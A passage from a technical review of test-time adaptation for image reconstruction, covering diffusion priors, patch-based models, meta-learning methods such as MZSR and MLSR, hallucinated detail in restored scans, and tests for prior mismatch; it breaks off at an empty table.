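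Chung and Ye (2024), in *Deep Diffusion Image Prior for Efficient OOD Adaptation in 3D Inverse Problems* (OOD means "out-of-distribution", or unlike the training data), placed this procedure in a more general framework. *PET Image Reconstruction Using Deep Diffusion Image Prior* (2025) writes its adaptation step as

θ̂ = the parameters with the lowest ‖y − A x̂(xₜ; θ)‖², for t = T, T − 1, …, 1

where xₜ is the noisy image at level t. At the first level, t = T, the input is pure noise, so the step is Deep Image Prior with a network that has already trained on other images. At each later level the input contains more of the emerging picture, so the method amounts to a series of Deep Image Prior fits, each starting from the last.

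Chung and Ye extended the method to three-dimensional scans, where reconstructing each slice separately can leave neighbouring slices that don't match. Their version can use existing solvers for whole volumes. According to *Regularizing INR with diffusion prior self-supervised 3D reconstruction of neutron computed tomography* (2026), it can also correct the estimate in different ways, as long as they use the adapted network. Chung and Ye report reconstructing several kinds of 3D scan with a model that had been trained only on artificial shapes.

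### Learning from patches

These methods have only one example to fit when they use a whole image. Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation Improves Inverse Problem Solving With Patch-Based Diffusion Models*, divided the image into patches to get many examples. Their network denoises patches of 64 by 64 pixels and receives each patch's position as an extra input. To denoise an image of 256 by 256 pixels, the program adds a border of zeros, covers the image with 25 patches and joins the denoised patches. It shifts the grid at random each time so that the seams don't stay in the same place.

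The loss is still the misfit between the reconstructed image and the measurement. Hu and colleagues show that it can't exceed a constant times

Σ over patches ‖patch of x₀ − denoised patch‖²

where x₀ is an image that reproduces the measurement exactly. The same parameters handle all 25 patches, so one measurement acts like 25 training examples. This is an argument for expecting less overfitting, not a proof of accuracy. Many images reproduce the measurement, and nothing in the bound makes x₀ the right one.

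Hu and colleagues trained patch-based and whole-image models on images of ellipses, then tested them on reconstructing CT scans from 20 and 60 angles, deblurring faces and enlarging faces fourfold. Adaptation improved results in every task, and the adapted patch model did better than the adapted whole-image model, which left artefacts in the CT scans. Each test used only ten images.

They also fine-tuned both kinds of model on ten clean images from the target collection. The whole-image model's reconstructions got much worse if this training ran too long, while the patch model stayed stable. When used to generate new images, the whole-image model also produced groups of nearly identical ones, a sign that it had memorised the ten.

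Their results conflict with those of Barbano and colleagues on which parameters to change. Low-rank additions did worse than adjusting the whole network, and extra tuning steps didn't reduce quality. Patches may explain this, since they provide more examples to constrain the many parameters. Adaptation also improved patch models trained on thousands of images of the right kind. In one CT test, a patch model trained on a different collection of CT scans and then adapted beat an unadapted model trained on the test collection.

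### Unknown damage

These methods all need the operator A, at least approximately, but it is often unknown for old photographs and phone pictures. TAO, a method from 2024, keeps a pretrained diffusion model of clean images and fits a small extra network to the test photograph. This network learns to imitate the unknown damage, much as the seismic method described earlier learned a correction to its operator, and TAO uses it to steer the sampling. TAO runs the same risk as the seismic method if the small network is too flexible.

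*Diffusion Image Prior* (Chihaoui and Favaro, 2025) builds on Deep Image Prior, replacing its untrained network with a pretrained diffusion model. It does not model the damage.

### When the wrong prior is good enough

Barbano and colleagues found that a prior trained on the wrong images could lower restoration quality by almost 10 dB. But in January 2026, Jia, Yuan and colleagues reported in *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance* that a diffusion model trained on bedrooms could, with its parameters unchanged, restore faces almost as well as one trained on faces.

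One method shortens the image model's sampling to three steps, which alone gives only blurry images, and searches for the starting noise z whose output best fits the measurement. The same search tends to fail with GANs. A likely reason it works here is that the starting noise has as many values as the image, while a GAN's latent code has far fewer. The method also holds out some measurements from the search and uses them to decide when to stop.

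The table gives PSNR in decibels for photographs with 70% of the pixels missing and for fourfold enlargement, both with noise. The last column shows results for a standard method that uses 1,000 steps and a model trained on the right kind of image.

| Task | Test images | Face model | Bedroom model | Church model | Standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing pixels | Faces | 33.78 | 32.76 | 32.62 | 31.98 |
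| Missing pixels | Bedrooms | 27.78 | 28.88 | 28.66 | 27.97 |
| Missing pixels | Churches | 23.56 | 24.22 | 24.93 | 24.15 |
| Enlargement | Faces | 31.27 | 30.34 | 30.10 | 26.82 |
| Enlargement | Bedrooms | 25.88 | 26.59 | 26.30 | 22.95 |
| Enlargement | Churches | 22.68 | 22.86 | 23.09 | 20.28 |

The right model was always best, but the wrong ones trailed it by only 0.2 to 1.4 dB. Comparison with the standard method is weaker evidence about priors, because that method restores images by a different procedure. Jia and colleagues don't claim that weak priors are better in general. In some cases, the wrong models' images also looked worse than their PSNR suggests. On churches with missing pixels, the face model scored 0.36 on LPIPS, a learned measure of visible difference for which lower is better, compared with 0.25 for the standard method.

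Jia and colleagues explain the small differences partly by how much the measurements say. They treat the prior as a list of M candidate images with different weights, where no weight is more than C times another. After a measurement, the probability of choosing any candidate other than the best-fitting one is at most

C · M · exp(−δm)

where m is the number of measured values and δ is the margin, per measured value, by which the best candidate fits better than the next. A different prior changes C, but more measurements shrink the whole expression exponentially.

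Suppose the prior makes a wrong image 1,000 times more probable than the true one, and each measured value multiplies the odds in favour of the true image by e^0.01, or about 1.01. A 256 by 256 colour image with 70% of its pixels missing still has about 59,000 measured values. Together they multiply the odds by about e⁵⁹⁰, so the prior makes no practical difference. A sixteenfold enlargement to the same size starts from a 16 by 16 image, which has only 768 values. These multiply the odds by about 2,200, so the true image ends up only about twice as probable as the wrong one.

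To check the margin, Jia and colleagues compared photographs within each collection. The closest wrong photograph always fit the observed pixels worse than the right one, by the equivalent of at least 38 grey levels. Different faces are therefore easy to tell apart, but two versions of the same scan, with and without a small tumour, would differ at only a few pixels, so the margin would be far smaller.

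The other part of their explanation is that pixel values vary in similar ways across all kinds of photographs. In images generated by the face and bedroom models, neighbouring pixels had a correlation of about 0.96, and the correlation fell with distance along nearly the same curve for both models. A model trained on bedrooms can therefore fill a one-pixel gap in a photograph of a cheek. Artificial ellipses have flat interiors and sharp edges, so they share less of this structure with a CT scan, which may be why Barbano and colleagues saw much larger losses.

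The wrong prior failed when the measurement left a large region empty. Jia and colleagues blanked out a square in photographs of churches and increased its size. As the square grew, the three-step models fell further behind the standard method, and the face model filled the hole with something that looked like part of a face, because the square contained no measured pixels to rule that out. At sixteenfold enlargement, all the methods did badly, but the standard method with its matched 1,000-step model still gave better pictures than the three-step models.

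Adapting the parameters helps little when the measurement contains few of the image's frequencies, because the model learns from that same measurement. PnP-TTT gained 2.7 dB when the scan contained half of the frequencies and under 0.2 dB when it contained a tenth.

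## What does adaptation cost, and can training shorten it?

An ordinary restoration network processes an image once, but a network that adapts also has to train on that image, which takes from under a second to more than an hour.

Shocher and colleagues used a Tesla K80, a graphics card from 2014, to time ZSSR, which trains from scratch on the photograph it enlarges. Mansour and colleagues timed their own TTT-MIM and three zero-shot denoisers on a 256-by-256-pixel colour photograph. One of these denoisers, ZS-N2N, trains a very small network. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues timed their data-consistency method on MRI slices. For comparison, *Principled Design of Diffusion-based Optimizers for Inverse Problems* (2026) gives times on an Nvidia A40 for diffusion models that reconstruct MRI slices without changing their parameters.

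| Method | Test image | Training steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZSSR, one stage | Photograph | Thousands | 54 seconds |
| ZSSR, six stages | Photograph | Thousands | About 5 minutes |
| Self2Self | Noisy photograph | 150,000 | 1.2 hours |
| Deep Image Prior | Noisy photograph | 3,000 to 5,000 | About 7 minutes |
| ZS-N2N | Noisy photograph | 3,000 | Half a minute |
| TTT-MIM | Noisy photograph | 8 | Under a second |
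| Data consistency, mismatched network | MRI slice | Until the held-out error rises | 1.2 to 12.9 minutes |
| Diffusion models, 100 network runs | MRI slice | None | 8 to 19 seconds |

The hardware and tasks differ, so only large differences in time mean much. Mansour and colleagues call their method five orders of magnitude faster than Self2Self. That would require a time of about 0.04 seconds, whereas a time "under a second" implies only that it is at least about 4,000 times faster. Slow methods also limit what researchers can test. Mansour and colleagues left the three zero-shot methods out of their test on DND's 1,000 images because running them would have taken thousands of GPU hours.

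### Steps, image size and starting point

Adaptation time is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. Each step runs the network forwards to compute the loss and backwards to compute the gradient. Among the diffusion methods, the backward run roughly doubled the time. Methods that only run the model forwards took about 8 seconds for 100 runs, while DPS, which also computes a gradient through the model each time, took 16.6 seconds.

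Adapting a diffusion model at every noise level, as Barbano and colleagues do, multiplies the computing time. Based on the A40 times, 100 levels with five training steps each would take roughly 100 seconds per slice instead of 8. Adapting a plug-and-play denoiser is also slow, because each training step follows about 100 runs of the denoiser, so 50 steps take about 5,000 runs.

Changing fewer parameters saves more memory than time, because the program still has to run forward and backward passes through the whole network. It also doesn't remove the need for careful stopping. According to *Patch-Based Diffusion Models Beat Whole-Image Models for Mismatched Distribution Inverse Problems* (2024), methods that freeze a diffusion model's original weights and train only a small addition still depend on early stopping and specially prepared starting images.

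Adaptation takes longer on larger images if each step uses the whole image. ZSSR trains on crops of fixed size, so its running time hardly depends on the size of the photograph. EDSR+, the large pretrained network it was compared with, took about 20 seconds on the same GPU for a 200 by 200 pixel photograph and 5 minutes for an 800 by 800 one. For photographs larger than that, ZSSR was faster even though it had to train first.

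The starting point affects the number of adaptation steps. In the MRI experiments, a U-Net trained on knees took 10.1 minutes to adapt to a brain slice, while one trained on brains took 3.3. Across the eight comparisons, the mismatched network took between 1.0 and 3.1 times as long as the matched one. At the slowest rate, 12.9 minutes per slice, a scan of 30 slices would take almost six and a half hours. TTT-MIM needs only eight steps partly because it starts from a trained denoiser and the noisy photograph, whereas Deep Image Prior starts from random parameters and random input.

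### Training for a good start

Meta-learning aims to find starting parameters from which a few adaptation steps are enough. Each training update takes a trial adaptation step, measures the resulting error, and changes the starting parameters to lower it. Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced the best-known version, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), in 2017.

Let i number the training tasks, such as removing different blurs. The trial step, or inner update, is

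θᵢ = θ − α · ∇Sᵢ(θ)

where Sᵢ is the loss used for adaptation and α the step size. The outer objective is the error after that step:

lowest over θ of Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ) = Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ − α · ∇Sᵢ(θ))

Here Lᵢ compares the output with the clean image, which is available during training. The program lowers the sum by gradient descent on the starting parameters:

θ ← θ − β · ∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ)

For a small α, this lowers the ordinary error and raises the dot product ∇Lᵢ · ∇Sᵢ, which, as explained earlier, determines whether an adaptation step helps.

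A tiny network shows why ordinary training isn't enough to make adaptation fast. It multiplies its input by a · b, and the right multiplier is 1 for half the images and 3 for the other half. Ordinary training on the squared error settles on a · b = 2, but every a and b with that product fit equally well. Suppose an image needs a multiplier of 3, the input is 1 and the step size is 0.01. One gradient step moves the multiplier to 2.10 from a = 1 and b = 2, but to 2.98 from a = 7 and b = 2/7. Both networks give the same output before adaptation, but the second adapts almost completely in one step.

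Too much sensitivity can make adapting worse than not adapting. With a = 12 and b = 1/6, the same step overshoots to 4.88.

### MZSR

Soh, Cho and Cho (2020), in *Meta-Transfer Learning for Zero-Shot Super-Resolution*, applied MAML to ZSSR. Their method, MZSR, has three stages:

1. **Ordinary training.** An eight-layer network with 225,000 parameters learns to enlarge photographs that the program has shrunk with bicubic interpolation.
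2. **Meta-training.** The program blurs and shrinks photographs with random Gaussian kernels, treating each kernel as a task. For each task it takes five inner steps with α = 0.01, then updates the starting parameters with β = 0.0001.
3. **Adaptation.** The program takes between one and ten ZSSR training steps on the test photograph, using its blur kernel, and then enlarges it.

The first stage gives the network general knowledge of photographs and makes the second more stable. MAML is known to train unstably because gradients computed through several inner steps can vanish or explode. To limit this, Soh and colleagues also measure the network's error after each of the five steps, and gradually shift the weight to the last one.

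The table lists PSNR in decibels for twofold enlargement of BSD100, the set of 100 photographs used earlier to test ZSSR. RCAN is a large network trained only on images shrunk with bicubic interpolation.

| Blur before shrinking | RCAN | ZSSR | MZSR, 1 step | MZSR, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic | 32.38 | 31.43 | 31.33 | 31.64 |
| Almost none (width 0.2) | 25.16 | 29.35 | 28.74 | 29.03 |
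| Round, width 2.0 | 26.89 | 30.57 | 30.58 | 31.09 |
| Elongated, widths 4.0 and 1.0 | 26.22 | 29.72 | 28.82 | 29.54 |
| Round, width 1.3, then bicubic | 28.27 | 30.74 | 29.02 | 31.25 |

After ten steps, MZSR beat ZSSR on three of the five blurs. But Soh and colleagues ran ZSSR in one stage. Shocher and colleagues' six-stage version scored 31.65 dB on the bicubic photographs, level with MZSR.

The gain in speed is much clearer. ZSSR took 142.72 seconds to enlarge an image of 256 by 256 pixels on a Titan XP graphics card. MZSR took 0.13 seconds with one adaptation step and 0.36 with ten, and RCAN took 1.72 without adaptation. MZSR's two times imply about 0.026 seconds per step, and at that rate ZSSR's time would be enough for roughly 5,600 steps. ZSSR was slower here than on the older K80, so software and settings evidently affect these times too.

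MZSR's speed depends on the blurs used in meta-training. For twofold enlargement, these had widths from 1 to 5, so a blur of width 0.2 was outside the range. On that blur, MZSR still beat RCAN by almost 4 dB after ten steps, but ZSSR, which isn't meta-trained, did better. ZSSR's lead over MZSR was 1.5 dB on Urban100, a set of city photographs. When Soh and colleagues widened meta-training to cover twofold to fourfold enlargement, MZSR scored 0.4 to 1.0 dB lower on twofold enlargement than the version specialised for it.

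The meta-trained network also restores images poorly until it adapts. Before the first adaptation step, its output looked strange and was worse than that of the other starting points Soh and colleagues compared. That step requires the right kernel, and a badly wrong one spoils the result.

*MetaF2N* (2023) criticises MZSR and the similar MLSR for relying heavily on a known degradation. It proposes adapting the network using faces in the photograph, which existing face restorers can repair even when the degradation is unknown.

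### MLSR

*Fast Adaptation to Super-Resolution Networks via Meta-Learning* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) applied MAML to existing super-resolution networks without changing their architecture. Its method, MLSR, treats each photograph as a task, while MZSR treats each blur as a task.

MLSR is also meta-trained with the same adaptation step it uses at test time. In MZSR's meta-training, the inner loss compares outputs with clean photographs, which aren't available at test time. MLSR's inner loss uses only the small photograph and a further shrunken copy of it, and only the outer objective uses the clean photograph. To save computation, MLSR uses a first-order version of MAML, which ignores how the inner gradient changes with the starting parameters.

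On photographs shrunk with bicubic interpolation, the gains were small. Five steps raised RCAN's score on Urban100 from 33.10 to 33.27 dB. After 100 steps, its score on BSD100 fell from 32.38 to 32.04 dB, because such a large network can quickly overfit to one photograph. A smaller network, IDN, improved from 31.95 to 32.23 dB on Urban100 after 100 steps. For threefold and fourfold enlargement, Park and colleagues found gains of about 0.04 dB at most.

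Adaptation had more to correct when the blur was unfamiliar. Park and colleagues meta-trained IDN on 38,000 random kernels and tested it on BSD100 with other kernels. It scored 26.19 dB before adapting, 26.82 after five steps, 27.32 after 20 and 27.75 after 100, while ZSSR scored 27.53. Adapting with 100 steps took 6 minutes for 100 city photographs on an RTX 2080 Ti, or 3.6 seconds each. ZSSR took more than three hours for the same photographs.

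For bicubic shrinking, five steps from the meta-trained start did about as well as 15 from the ordinarily trained one. For unfamiliar blurs, five steps did about as well as 350 from the ordinary start. But in a separate test with a nearly identical starting score, fine-tuning the ordinary IDN for 1,000 steps reached 28.47 dB on BSD100. Meta-learning saved most of the steps, but it doesn't seem to have improved on what longer fine-tuning could achieve.

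### Updates inside the network

Test-time training layers build the gradient step into the network itself. When an image reaches such a layer, the layer

1. computes three sets of features from it: inputs k, targets v and queries q,
2. uses a small inner model with weights W to predict the targets from the inputs,
3. takes a gradient step on the prediction loss, which changes W, and
4. applies the updated inner model to the queries and passes the result on.

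The step can be very cheap. Suppose the inner model multiplies each input by W and the loss is −Σ v · (Wk), which is lower when predictions and targets point the same way. The updated weights are then

W* = W + η · Σ v kᵀ

and the output for a query q is

W*q = Wq + η · Σ v (k · q)

The layer sums the targets, giving more weight to those whose inputs resemble the query. It needs no backward pass through the rest of the network, and it returns to the original W for the next image.

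When a network is adapted by fine-tuning on a separate loss, its original training includes no check that a step on that loss lowers the true error, unless the designers used meta-learning. With test-time training layers, ordinary training backpropagates the restoration error through the inner step, so the starting W and the layers that compute k, v and q learn to make that step useful. This resembles meta-learning, but the update is part of every pass through the network, with no adaptation stage beforehand.

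*TTTIR* uses a small convolution as the inner model. Ordinary test-time training layers learn to reconstruct the current features, but its layers learn to match the network's estimate of what the features should be at the next stage of restoration. The network takes two such steps in each block by default.

It averaged 32.35 dB over five sets of rainy photographs, against 31.97 dB for the best earlier network, and scored 29.57 dB against 28.60 dB on photographs with raindrops on the lens. On two sets of hazy photographs, it averaged 27.80 dB, slightly below the best competitor's 27.84 dB. The version for dark photographs has only 0.787 million parameters.

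Adding the inner updates to a plain network raised its score from 28.06 to 29.35 dB on heavy rain and from 34.66 to 37.15 dB on light rain, and required about 15% more computation. The complete design required two and a half times the plain network's computation. It scored 30.51 dB on heavy rain, but its 37.17 dB on light rain was only 0.02 dB better than with the inner updates alone.

These results show that the layers improve restoration, but most of the tests used the same kinds of damage as the training. In the only test across collections, TTTIR was trained on one collection of dark photographs and scored 30.78 dB on another, compared with 23.76 dB on the original. The second collection may be easier, so the higher score is weak evidence of robustness.

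Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *U-TTT*, tested mismatches directly with a network that removes noise from positron emission tomography (PET) scans, which show where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. A lower dose of tracer exposes the patient to less radiation but gives a noisier image. They trained the network on scans from one machine with the dose reduced by factors of 2, 3, 6 and 12, then tested it on other dose reductions and two unfamiliar machines. The table gives average PSNR in decibels for U-TTT and VQPET, a network that doesn't update itself.

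| Test scans | VQPET | U-TTT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar machine and doses | 48.11 | 48.91 | 0.80 |
| Dose reductions of 4 and 10 | 46.19 | 46.86 | 0.67 |
| Two unfamiliar machines | 42.11 | 43.10 | 0.99 |

U-TTT was better everywhere, but its lead hardly grew on unfamiliar scans, so it looks more like a generally better network than one especially good at handling mismatch. The dose test was also fairly easy, since reductions of 4 and 10 lie between those used in training. Yang and colleagues argue that training the inner step on the final error keeps the two objectives aligned, but that alignment comes from the training data and is not guaranteed to hold on a new machine.

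### When the parameters must stay fixed

Some users can't change a network's parameters, even if they have time to. *Unsupervised Few-Shot Sample Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Minimization* (Oprescu, 2025), a master's thesis on image classifiers, lists several cases. Cloud services accept an image and return an answer without giving access to the model. Some devices store the network in firmware that the user can't modify, and some military and financial systems check cryptographically that the model hasn't changed.

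Oprescu also writes that changing a model in a certified medical device invalidates the device's certification in the United States and Europe, but US law allows exceptions. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the Food and Drug Administration approve a plan for specified future changes together with a device, so the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This provision suits planned updates better than a network that retrains itself on every patient's scan.

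A manufacturer could instead try to certify the whole adaptation procedure. If the program restores the original parameters after each scan, the procedure never changes. The same is true of a network with test-time training layers, whose stored weights stay fixed. But the manufacturer would have to test the adapted outputs as well as the original network, including cases where adaptation makes the image worse.

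Changing the input avoids this problem. Oprescu's method multiplies an image's pixel values by one adjustable number, chosen to make a frozen classifier more confident. The method still needs gradients through the classifier, which a cloud service that returns only outputs doesn't provide. For super-resolution, the correction filter described earlier can work with such a service when the blur is known, because it needs only the network's output.

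## Can one tell that adaptation helped without the clean image?

A manufacturer can test an adaptation procedure on images whose clean versions it has and count how often the procedure makes the restoration worse, but a user with a new scan has no clean version to compare against. The user sees only the self-supervised loss, which almost always falls because each step moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. Whether the true error also falls depends on how well its gradient aligns with the gradient of the self-supervised loss, and computing that alignment requires the clean image.

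### How a falling loss can mislead

One cause is noise. Running Deep Image Prior until the loss reached zero would return the noisy photograph itself. With noise of σ = 25, the photograph scores about 20.2 dB, 9 dB worse than the output Ulyanov and colleagues got by stopping early.

A wrong degradation model can make the result worse even if the program stops at the right time. On noisy photographs, replacing ZSSR's default blur kernel with KernelGAN's estimate lowered the score by more than 5 dB. The loss is little help in detecting this, because the program makes its training pairs with the same wrong kernel, and the network can learn to undo that blur very well.

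Adaptation can also overwrite useful training, as happened to most of the MRI networks trained with the supervised loss alone.

Finally, the input may contain too little information to correct the network. *When the Prior Is Wrong* (Wang and Bouman, 2026) studied this with simulated observations of black holes by the Event Horizon Telescope. The telescope, a network of radio dishes around the world, records only a sparse set of an image's frequencies. Wang and Bouman added a bright spot to the black holes and adapted a diffusion model that had never seen such spots, using Chung and Ye's method and a patch-based version of it. In one series of images, adaptation recovered the spot only once it was so bright that the unadapted model reconstructed it too. With fainter spots, the unadapted output already fitted the measurements reasonably well, so adaptation had little error to reduce. A low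 loss before adaptation therefore doesn't show that the prior is right.

### Invented detail

The null space is the hardest case, because two outputs can fit the measurement equally well even when one contains an invented detail. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines such hallucinations as content that the restoration procedure added or greatly amplified, that looks meaningful rather than like random noise, and that is unfaithful to the true scene. Blur and lost texture don't count. Some hallucinations are visible artefacts, but others look plausible and can be detected only by comparison with the clean image. In one example, DPS, a standard diffusion method, restored a blurred face and added part of a pair of glasses.

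Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, worked out which inventions can escape the data-consistency loss. Let x be the true image and x + d the output, where d is the invented detail. The measurement y differs from f(x) by noise of size less than ε. If the output also reproduces y to within ε, the triangle inequality gives

‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖ < 2ε

So if an output fits the measurement, any false details in it must have little effect on the measurement. This rules out large errors in what the scanner recorded, but allows any change in the null space.

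The more the plausible candidates differ, the larger the invented details can be. Suppose a camera records only the average of two pixels, 15, and the only plausible pairs are (10, 20) and (20, 10). They lie 14.1 apart, so any answer is at least 7.1 away from one of them. A network that returns (10, 20) is exactly right in one case and wrong by 14.1 in the other. Iagaru and colleagues prove more generally that a network whose outputs are plausible, fit the measurement and hardly vary must invent details for some true image. Adapting the network can change which candidate it picks, but it adds no measurement that would show which one is correct. The held-out stopping rule from MRI doesn't show this either, because it checks predictions only of frequencies that the scanner recorded.

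Iagaru and colleagues showed this by training networks to enlarge small, blurred pictures of handwritten digits. They left the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. A network trained without noise restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly. Networks trained with noise invented parts of digits, even though all their outputs, when shrunk, matched the small pictures to within the noise. In one case a 4 came out as a 9. The researchers then shrank the false 9, made 50 copies with different random noise and restored each one. Every output was closer to the false 9 than to the true 4, so getting the same answer repeatedly doesn't show that it's correct.

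The problem also occurs in hospitals. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning method for reconstructing accelerated MRI scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts. In two patients, artefacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other scans of the same patients showed no lesions. That network wasn't adapted to each patient, but the same ambiguity arises with an adapted network.

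Without the clean image, careful inspection often doesn't reveal whether adaptation helped. Jin and colleagues compared DPS with RPU, their modification of it, which keeps DPS's measurement correction but checks that the diffusion model's proposed change is stable before accepting it. Three readers compared the two methods' outputs for 1,000 faces, first without the clean image and then with it. The table shows the number of faces for which most readers preferred RPU, preferred DPS, or had no clear preference.

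| Damage | Clean image hidden (RPU / DPS / tie) | Clean image shown (RPU / DPS / tie) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing square | 68 / 6 / 926 | 102 / 10 / 888 |
| Gaussian blur | 7 / 6 / 987 | 25 / 4 / 971 |
| Motion blur | 2 / 4 / 994 | 23 / 5 / 972 |

Across the two kinds of blur, readers split 9 to 10 when they couldn't see the clean image and favoured RPU 48 to 9 when they could. Most comparisons were ties even with the clean image, so the result rests on a few dozen images. DPS had the better FID, a common measure of how realistic a set of images looks, in all three tasks, although RPU's outputs were closer to the true faces by PSNR. Choosing between the methods by FID would therefore have meant choosing the less faithful outputs. Jin and colleagues point out that RPU reduces hallucinations but gives the user no indication of whether a particular image contains one.

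### Testing one detail

Iagaru and colleagues describe a way to question a single detail when the operator is linear and known. Suppose a restored scan shows a small bright spot, and a radiologist wants to know whether the measurement supports it. The procedure is:

1. Take a patch of ordinary tissue from another image and compute the change that would replace the spot with it.
2. Keep only the null-space part of that change.
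3. Add this part to the restored scan and blend the edges.

The new image fits the measurement about as well as the old one. If it looks realistic and the spot has gone, the scan can't show whether the spot exists. If the spot remains, or the new image looks unnatural, the measurement does constrain whether the spot is there.

With the two-pixel camera, step 2 turns a change of (0, 10) into (−5, 5), which keeps much of the contrast between the pixels. It turns a change of (10, 10) into (0, 0), because the camera would have recorded that change.

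The method needs a person to pick the detail, supply the alternative and judge whether the result looks real. Its second step could also be applied to the difference between the adapted and unadapted outputs, to separate the changes that can be tested against the measurement from those that can't.

### Measuring the mismatch

Another approach is to estimate a network's typical errors in advance. *CHEM* (Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues, 2025) does this for features at different positions and scales. Using a set of images with known clean versions, it sets an interval around each predicted feature so that the true value falls outside with probability at most a chosen α. This guarantee holds only if the new image comes from the same distribution as that set. But people adapt networks when that condition fails, and adaptation also changes the network, while the intervals were calibrated for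 the network before adaptation.

Shoushtari, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Detection of Distribution Shift in Inverse Problems using Diffusion Models*, need no clean test images. They estimate how far a set of test images lies from a diffusion model's training images, starting from the identity for relative entropy given earlier. For perfect denoisers, the extra error of the wrong one equals the average squared difference between the two outputs, so the identity becomes

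D(Q‖P) = ½ ∫ average ‖output of the Q denoiser − output of the P denoiser‖² dρ

where Q is the test images, P the training images and ρ one divided by the noise variance. The clean image now matters only as part of the denoisers' noisy input. Shoushtari and colleagues replace that input with the recorded components plus added noise, and give more weight to components that the operators seldom record.

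In one test, the estimate from 20 measurements was 2.10, compared with 1.97 from the clean images. The estimates also ranked the collections sensibly, with painted portraits closer to face photographs than animal faces or microscope images were.

This method can't assess a single input because it needs measurements from different operators that together record every part of the image, and a diffusion model trained on the same kind of image as the test image. A user who had such a model would probably restore the image with it instead of adapting one trained on a different kind.

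Shoushtari and colleagues used the estimate to study adaptation. They tuned a model of animal faces on partly masked photographs of human faces, and the estimated distance fell as restoration quality improved. In one test of filling in missing regions, PSNR rose from 25.84 dB to 26.14 dB after tuning on 64 photographs and to 26.52 dB after tuning on 128. A model trained on human faces scored 28.36 dB, so tuning on 128 photographs closed 27% of the gap. They didn't use the estimate to choose when to adapt or stop.

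### Checks that work on one measurement

Sprunck, Pereyra and Liaudat (2025), in *Bayesian Model Selection and Misspecification Testing in Imaging Inverse Problems*, get two measurements out of one by adding noise. If y contains Gaussian noise e of known variance σ², they draw fresh noise w of the same variance and compute

y⁺ = y + c·w

y⁻ = y − w/c

The noise is e + c·w in y⁺ and e − w/c in y⁻. The product of the two averages σ² − σ² = 0, so the errors in one copy can't be predicted from those in the other. With c = 1/3, y⁺ is barely noisier than y, with a variance of 1.11σ², while y⁻ has a variance of 10σ².

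The program restores both copies several times with the same diffusion model and measures how much the results differ. The model's prior has more influence on the restoration of the noisier copy. A suitable prior gives similar results for both copies, but an unsuitable one adds features of the model's training images when restoring the noisier copy, so the results differ more.

Sprunck and colleagues took an existing diffusion model of face photographs and set the alarm threshold using 60 blurred face photographs. The check then flagged all the blurred bedroom, animal and general photographs. It flagged 87% of blurred painted portraits, falling to 73% and then 60% as the blur widened. It wrongly flagged at most 6.7% of familiar images. With a model trained on brain scans, it flagged every knee scan at both fourfold and eightfold acceleration. The check therefore catches gross mismatches well,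 but it misses more of the subtle ones as the measurement loses detail, which is when the prior has the most influence.

A second score tests the assumed operator by applying it to the images restored from y⁻ and comparing the results with y⁺. From a single measurement, it identified the right blur kernel out of five very similar ones in 13 of 15 cases (87%), compared with 40% and 47% for two versions of an older method. This would help with a wrong kernel like the one that misled ZSSR, as long as the correct kernel is among the candidates. The score can't judge invented detail, because images that differ only in the operator's null space get the same score.

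Another check compares several priors by their evidence, the probability that each one assigns to the actual measurement. In an earlier paper, Wang and Bouman (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Evidence Estimation of Score Based Priors for Model Selection*, estimate it for diffusion models using

log p(y) = average of log p(y | x) over restored images − D(restored images‖prior)

The first term measures how well the restored images fit. The second measures how far the measurement moved them from what the model generates by itself.

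They applied this to the Event Horizon Telescope's observations of M87*, the black hole in the galaxy M87, using five diffusion models as priors. Two were trained on different physical simulations of black holes, and the others on general space images, faces and handwritten zeros. All five produced images that fitted the data about equally well, so the fit alone couldn't identify the best prior. The evidence was highest for the model trained on the more detailed simulations and lowest for the model trained on the other simulations, below even the face and zero models. The model with the lowest evidence generated such a narrow range of images that it gave almost no probability to anything else.

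Wang and Bouman also checked whether the best model was good enough. For 100 simulated observations, the log evidence averaged 250.7 with a standard deviation of 23.9. The log evidence for the real observation was 231.5, about 0.8 standard deviations below that average and within the normal range.

### PIVOT

An overall score like this can't show which assumption is wrong. PIVOT, the method introduced in *When the Prior Is Wrong*, tests assumptions that the user names. The user describes a possible flaw in the training images, such as missing bright spots, and gives it a strength a between 0 (the original images) and 1. PIVOT trains a diffusion model on images with every strength, restores the measurement once with all strengths allowed, and calculates which strengths could have produced the restored images. This gives

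p(a | y) ∝ p(a) · p(y | a)

where p(a) is how probable each strength was beforehand and p(y | a) is the evidence for it.

Wang and Bouman illustrate the limits in three situations, using one measurement and a simple Gaussian prior. In a numerical version, an image has two unrelated pixels, the prior puts both near 0, and an almost noiseless measurement of the first gives 2. The restored image is about (2, 0).

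- Suppose the proposed flaw raises only the second pixel. The measurement never sees that pixel, so the evidence is the same for every strength.
- Suppose the flaw raises both pixels together. The evidence is highest when the prior expects (2, 2), which becomes the restored image. If the true image is (2, −1), the squared error rises from 1 to 9.
- If the true image is (2, 2), the same change lowers the squared error from 4 to 0.

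The measurement and the evidence are identical in the last two situations, so only outside knowledge that the two pixels tend to rise together can justify the change. Adaptation relies on a similar assumption, except that the network's architecture determines the link between the pixels and the user doesn't see it.

Wang and Bouman tested whether PIVOT can detect a flaw by running it on simulated observations with and without that flaw. For M87*, the flaws were an extra bright spot and a stretched ring. PIVOT recovered the strength of simulated spots well, but it often reported stretching in rings that had none. The table shows the percentage of 64 ordinary simulations that had a lower estimated strength than the real observation on each of four days in April 2017.

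| Proposed flaw | 5 April | 6 April | 10 April | 11 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
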